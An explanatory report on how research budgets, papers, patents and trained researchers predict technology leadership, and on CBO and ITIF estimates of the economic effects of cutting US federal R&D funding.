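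Researchers' preference for citing work from their own country can have a large effect on citation counts. Suppose country A publishes 800 papers and country B 200, all equally good, and each paper cites ten others. If researchers are twice as likely to cite a given paper from their own country as one from abroad, A's papers will get about 10.6 citations each and B's about 7.8. A tracker that counts highly cited papers would then make A's research look better as well as more plentiful.

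### Research that nobody publishes

Companies increasingly keep their best AI research to themselves. They contributed to 17 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2021 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Yet in 2025 companies on their own produced 87 of the 95 notable models, while universities on their own produced one. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95.

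As a result, paper counts now mostly leave out the companies that matter most for the market. This makes the United States look weaker in AI than it is, since more of its AI research happens in companies. Military research has the same problem, and Schmid warns that his method may not work for subjects such as nuclear engineering, where governments keep much of the progress secret.

### Knowledge that crosses borders

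Shi Zhengrong studied solar cells for his doctorate at the University of New South Wales, in one of the best groups in the field. Australian taxpayers helped pay for the research. In 2001 he founded Suntech in Wuxi, China, and it became one of the world's largest makers of solar panels. A count of Australian papers and doctorates in 1995 would have shown strength in solar power, but most of the manufacturing went to China.

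Countries differ in how well they can use research from elsewhere. Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues (2026), in *The network advantage*, studied 26 Chinese regions from 2006 to 2020. Writing AI papers with researchers in other regions led to more AI patents, but almost only where private companies did most of the high-tech research. Regions dominated by state-owned or foreign companies gained almost nothing from such collaboration.

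That result concerns regions in one country, but it fits a pattern across countries. *The scientific influence of nations on global scientific and technological development* (2017) reports that countries whose businesses spend more on research also produce more of the papers that patents cite. Either companies make a country's science more practical, or rich countries have more of both business research and cited papers. In either case, a paper count is incomplete without information about local companies.

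Fast copying also reduces the value of being first. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, points out that a country without its own breakthroughs suffers less if it can quickly copy those made elsewhere. Japan did this with cars and televisions, and China did it with solar cells.

### Budgets, papers, patents and people

The indicators that move earliest tend to be the least reliable.

| Indicator | When it moves | Reliability as a forecast of market leadership | Main weakness |
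|---|---|---|---|
| Research budgets | At once | Lowest | Include weapons and development, and rise with national income |
| Papers | About 4 years after a project starts | Low | Anyone can use them, and companies publish less |
| Trained people | About 7 or 8 years after the budget decision | Medium | They move |
| Patents | Often about 10 years after a grant | Highest, if weighted for quality | Rise with market share, and subsidies inflate them |

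Patents rank as the most reliable of the three indicators, because the study of exports supports them and because Japan's strength showed in its patents but not in its papers. This ranking is uncertain, because a country can have excellent patents and still lose the market, as Japan later did in semiconductors, and China's patent counts are nearly useless unless they are adjusted for quality.

Budgets rank last as a predictor, but a country that spends almost nothing on research will rarely lead in a technology that depends on science. Among countries that spend a lot, total spending does little to predict which will lead. Spending on a particular field is probably a better predictor, though in AI even that would have pointed to expert systems in 1985.

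The case for trained people rests mostly on anecdotes, such as the returning scientists behind China's drug industry. Some measures of talent are really counts of papers. CSIS cites a study in which China passed the United States in top scientists by 2024 (32,511 to 31,781), but the study defined top scientists as people who had written influential papers.

It also matters whether graduates stay in the country, which a count of degrees doesn't measure. Foreign students earn 38% of American doctorates in science and engineering, and 68% of them are still in the United States about ten years later. So roughly a quarter of these doctorates go to foreign students who stay, and an eighth to those who leave.

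Stanford HAI tries to track the movement of talent directly, and finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. This could be an early sign of trouble for American companies. But the underlying data cover only talent outside China, so they don't show how many of the people who stayed away now work for China, America's main competitor.

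## Projections of what present budget changes will do

In 2025 the White House proposed cutting federal research funding outside the Defense Department by about a third. Congress refused, but economists have estimated what a change of that size would do.

### Proposals, appropriations and spending

A figure for federal research funding can mean what the president requests, what Congress appropriates, what agencies commit to particular grants (obligations), or what they have paid out (outlays). "Obligations" and "outlays" are the terms used in official statistics, such as NCSES's *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026).

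President Trump requested $181.4 billion for research and development in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. That was 6% less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025). The Defense Department would have received $21 billion more, so all other agencies combined would have received about $32 billion less.

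The table compares the requests listed in ITIF's *How Reducing Federal R&D Reduces GDP Growth* with what Congress then did, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service report. The columns cover slightly different parts of each budget, but the gaps between them are too large for that to matter.

| Agency | Requested change for 2026 | Change Congress made |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | −66% | −3% |
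| NASA | −47% | −2% |
| National Institutes of Health | −39% | +1% |
| Department of Energy | −21% | −0.4% |
| Defense Department | +21% | +3% |

In January 2026, the president signed the package that funds many of the science agencies (Zhang 2026, *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*). The 2027 budget is still undecided. House appropriators backed cuts of 20% to the National Science Foundation and 17% to NASA's science programmes, while Senate drafts would raise both modestly (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). A stopgap law funds the government until December 11 and pauses a plan to give political appointees control of science grants (Kovac, *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*).

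Appropriations barely changed, but the number and timing of grants did. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges, reports that the National Institutes of Health committed its whole grants budget in both 2025 and 2026, yet awarded about 56,600 grants in 2026, down from 64,000 in 2024. Many came late, partly because of the autumn 2025 government shutdown. By the end of March 2026, the agency had made 54% fewer new and competing awards than by the same date two years earlier, though it had almost caught up by September.

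The agency is awarding fewer grants partly because it now pays for more projects in full at the start. Suppose a project costs $1 million a year for four years. With $8 million, the agency can fund eight projects this year if it pays year by year, but only two if it pays in advance. Those two need no more money later, so the number of grants should eventually recover, but laboratories may have let people go by then. *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved* (Kim, 2026) cites experts who say that the agency's steady total hides deeper disruptions.

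The National Science Foundation was over $1 billion behind on its awards nine days before the 2026 fiscal year ended, according to Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026). The shortfall is more than a tenth of the agency's budget.

### Research as capital

Economists at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) have built two models of how research funding affects the economy. In *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026) apply both to an extra $30 billion a year for civilian research from 2027 to 2036, an increase of about a third over current spending. They assume a cut would have roughly the opposite effect of an increase, so the results also show approximately what the White House's proposed cut would have done if it had lasted ten years.

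The first model treats research as capital and starts with the delay before agencies spend the money Congress gives them. On average, they spend about three-quarters of an appropriation within two years and take up to seven years to spend all of it. NASA spends nearly 60% of its money for deep space exploration systems in the first year. The National Science Foundation spends less than 20% of its money for basic research in the first year and takes about seven years to spend the rest.

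Relying mostly on evidence from Fieldhouse and Mertens, Campbell and colleagues estimate that each extra dollar of federal research spending leads others, including companies, to spend another 25 cents on research.

The effect on productivity grows for 15 years after the money is spent and fades over the next 15. This timing also comes mainly from Fieldhouse and Mertens. Campbell and colleagues compared it with the two other recent studies of American productivity, by Antolin-Diaz and Surico and by Gazzani and colleagues, and found broadly similar timing. Fieldhouse and Mertens also gave CBO an unpublished extension of their results from 15 years to 20, in which the effect declines after year 15. This decline is some evidence against a peak at 25 or 30 years for the average civilian project.

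The last step is depreciation, which economists usually put at 16% a year, the standard rate in the American national accounts. Campbell and colleagues argue that this rate measures how quickly research stops earning money for its owner, but an invention that earns its owner nothing after ten years may still be useful to everybody else.

They looked for a better rate in patent citations. New citations to a patent peak about four years after the application and then fall by roughly 6% a year. If one also counts citations to the patents that cited it, the peak comes after about 11 years and the decline is about 4% a year. Another version of the calculation gives 12%. They averaged four such estimates to get about 7%. Campbell and colleagues had used 5% in their presentation two months earlier.

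The choice of depreciation rate matters a great deal over long periods. After ten years, $100 of research capital is worth $17 at an annual rate of 16%, $48 at 7% and $60 at 5%. Some growth theorists would use zero because they argue that knowledge remains useful forever.

### Research as people

The second model tracks the people whom the money employs and trains. About 54% of federal civilian research money pays for labour. Some of it draws in people who would otherwise have done other work, but in the model they leave research when the money stops. It also trains new scientists, who remain more productive for the rest of their careers. Campbell and colleagues assume that a new researcher contributes for 25 years.

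To value training, they looked at who patents. Over five years, patent applications named 19% of American researchers with doctorates and 7% of those with only bachelor's degrees. They also assume that a researcher who doesn't patent adds half as much to productivity as one who does. On those numbers alone, the average contributions are:

doctorate: 0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.595

bachelor's degree: 0.07 × 1 + 0.93 × 0.5 = 0.535

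So a doctorate makes a researcher only about 11% more productive, though the full calculation also adjusts for whether researchers are foreign-born. The model assumes that every additional doctoral graduate would otherwise have worked in research with less education, so this small difference is most of what training adds. That seems low given the history of neural networks, where a few well-trained students mattered enormously, but such students may be too rare to affect an average.

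### Results after ten and thirty years

In both models, the extra $300 billion raises output by about 0.1% in 2036, according to Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026). In the first model, the gain in total factor productivity peaks at 0.4% in 2047, and potential output is about 0.3% higher in 2056. In the second, potential output is only about 0.1% higher in 2056, but the gain from training is permanent.

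CBO gives the two models equal weight. The table shows the combined results in present values.

| How the government pays | Output gained, 2027–2036 | Output gained, 2027–2056 | Share of the gain after 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By borrowing | $102 billion | $823 billion | 88% |
| By cutting other spending | $75 billion | $882 billion | 91% |

Congress usually judges a bill by its effects over ten years, so it would miss about nine-tenths of the benefit of research spending. Over ten years, a dollar of research adds only 35 to 48 cents to output and looks like a waste of money. Over 30 years, it adds $3.57 to $3.82. The share of the benefit that comes after the first ten years is even larger than the table shows, because CBO discounts future output at 7% a year. Some of the early gain is also unrelated to discoveries, because any government spending of borrowed money raises demand for a while.

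Research doesn't pay for itself in the federal budget, even over 30 years. Each dollar spent on it adds $2.32 to deficits if the government borrows the money and 11 cents if it cuts other spending instead. The main reason is that faster growth pushes up interest rates, so the government pays more interest on its whole debt as it refinances. Cutting research could therefore reduce deficits and still leave the country poorer.

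These estimates are much lower than the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) previous ones. In its *Preliminary Analysis of How Federal Investment in Nondefense Research and Development Affects the Economy* (2025), CBO projected that the same $30 billion a year would raise output by 0.1% in 2035, 0.5% in 2045 and 0.8% in 2055. A dollar of research paid for by other cuts added $7.60 to output over 30 years, which is twice the new figure and close to the $7.40 that Fieldhouse and Mertens's results imply. Part of the change is probably because the 2025 analysis assumed that research raises output permanently, while in the first of the new models the gain eventually fades.

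Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence. Both models depend heavily on Fieldhouse and Mertens, whose results come mostly from changes in NASA's budget. NASA now accounts for about 13% of civilian research spending, while the National Institutes of Health accounts for half. Nobody else has measured how federal money changes the total number of researchers in the country. A newer study by Cook and two co-authors suggests that federal money also increases the number of science bachelor's graduates, which would make the effect on the workforce last longer than the second model assumes.

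The projections also assume that each billion dollars of a budget change has the same effect. If reviewers can tell good projects from bad ones, a cut should eliminate the weakest projects first, and each further billion cut should do more damage. A rough check against medical research found no strong sign of this pattern, but CBO has no basis for estimating the effects of changes above $30 billion a year.

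### The estimate of a trillion dollars

A far larger cost appears in ITIF's *Twenty Percent Cut to Federal R&D Would Cost the US Economy* (2025). The think tank calculated what would happen if the government cut all its research spending by 20% in 2026 and then held it there. The answer depends on what spending would have been otherwise:

| Without the cut, research spending would have | Research spending lost over ten years | Output lost over ten years |
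|---|---|---|
| Stayed at its 2025 level | $407 billion | $717 billion |
| Grown with the economy | $620 billion | About $1 trillion |
| Grown relative to the economy at China's rate | $985 billion | Almost $1.5 trillion |

The trillion-dollar figure comes from the second row, where "20 percent" refers only to the cut from the 2025 level. By 2035, spending would be a third lower than if it had grown with the economy.

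The first row is the easiest to compare with CBO's work. ITIF projects a loss of $1.76 of output for each dollar cut, while CBO's combined estimate is 36 to 49 cents over the same ten years. Discounting explains little of the gap, since it would lower ITIF's figure only to about $1.50.

Most of the gap comes from timing. ITIF calculates that a cut of $40.7 billion in 2026 would shrink the national stock of research capital by 0.33%. It multiplies this by 0.23, an estimate of how strongly output responds to research capital, and gets a loss of $23.1 billion in the same year. This assumes that a grant canceled in spring would have raised output by December. In ITIF's projection, the loss from each year's cut is therefore largest in the first year and then shrinks by 15% a year, whereas in CBO's projection it grows for 15 years.

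The projected total depends heavily on when the losses begin. ITIF projects losses of $23.1 billion in the first year, $41.7 billion in the second, and $717 billion over the decade. If the same losses began eight years later, only the first two years of losses would fall within the decade, and they would total about $65 billion.

In the long run ITIF's assumptions are the more cautious ones. If the loss from a single year's cut starts at $23.1 billion and shrinks by 15% a year, it adds up to

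23.1 ÷ 0.15 = $154 billion

or about $3.80 for each dollar cut. CBO's figure over 30 years is $3.64 to $3.90, but that is after discounting, which reduces a loss 20 years away by about three-quarters. Without discounting, CBO's estimate would be much higher than ITIF's.

ITIF's estimate has other weaknesses. It assumes that defence research, about half of the federal total, helps the economy as much as civilian research does. It also puts the stock of research capital at $12.5 trillion. At 15% depreciation, the country would have to spend almost $1.9 trillion a year to maintain that stock, twice what it actually spends. Using a smaller stock would raise the estimated loss, because the cut would be proportionally bigger.

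The comparison with China is weaker still. ITIF writes that a cut would bring China almost $1.5 trillion closer to the American economy, but it calculated only American output under different American budgets. CBO's models also leave out foreign competitors, so both can be used to estimate how much richer research would make the United States, but not to predict which country will lead.

*Costs of Cutting Funding Scientific Research* (2025), from IMPA at American University, finds that a 25% cut in public research would lower output by about 3.8% in the long run. That is more than ten times the largest effect that CBO now reports for 2056, though the two are not directly comparable because CBO's change ends after ten years and IMPA's appears to be permanent. Still, the estimates differ so widely that the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

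### What should change first

If the models are right, the effects of a large cut in the 2027 budget should appear in the order below. The dates are based on Fieldhouse and Mertens's timing.

| Sign | Years after the decision | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies pay out less | Mostly the first 2 | 2027–2028 |
| Fewer people work as researchers | 3 to 8 | 2030–2035 |
| Fewer students finish science doctorates | From about 7 | From about 2034 |
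| Inventors produce fewer valuable patents | 7 to 13 | 2034–2040 |
| Productivity is lower | 8 to 15 | 2035–2042 |

Company research spending would be another early test. CBO expects it to fall by 25 cents for each dollar cut from federal spending. If it rose instead, the models would be wrong about the direction of the change, and critics who say that public money replaces private research would have a stronger case.

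The number of researchers is probably the most useful sign, because it should change well before productivity does and the second model depends on it. Productivity will be nearly useless as a test, because ten years after a $30 billion change, output differs by only about 0.1%. Statisticians often revise a single year's growth by more than that, and Jason Furman estimates that building data centres had already added about three times as much to output by 2026.

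The cuts now before Congress are also much smaller than $30 billion. The House's 20% cut to the National Science Foundation would save about $1.75 billion a year. If the effects are proportional to the size of the cut and it lasts ten years, output in 2056 would be 0.006% to 0.02% lower. Basic research may well do more good per dollar than the average project, but even ten times that effect would be hard to see in national statistics.

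American doctoral programmes admitted fewer students in 2026, and the National Institutes of Health awarded fewer grants, although Congress had barely changed research budgets. Both of CBO's models start from appropriations, so they would predict almost no effect from what happened in 2025 and 2026. If the number of new doctorates falls in about 2032, the fall will have been foreseeable from grant and admission figures but not from budget totals.
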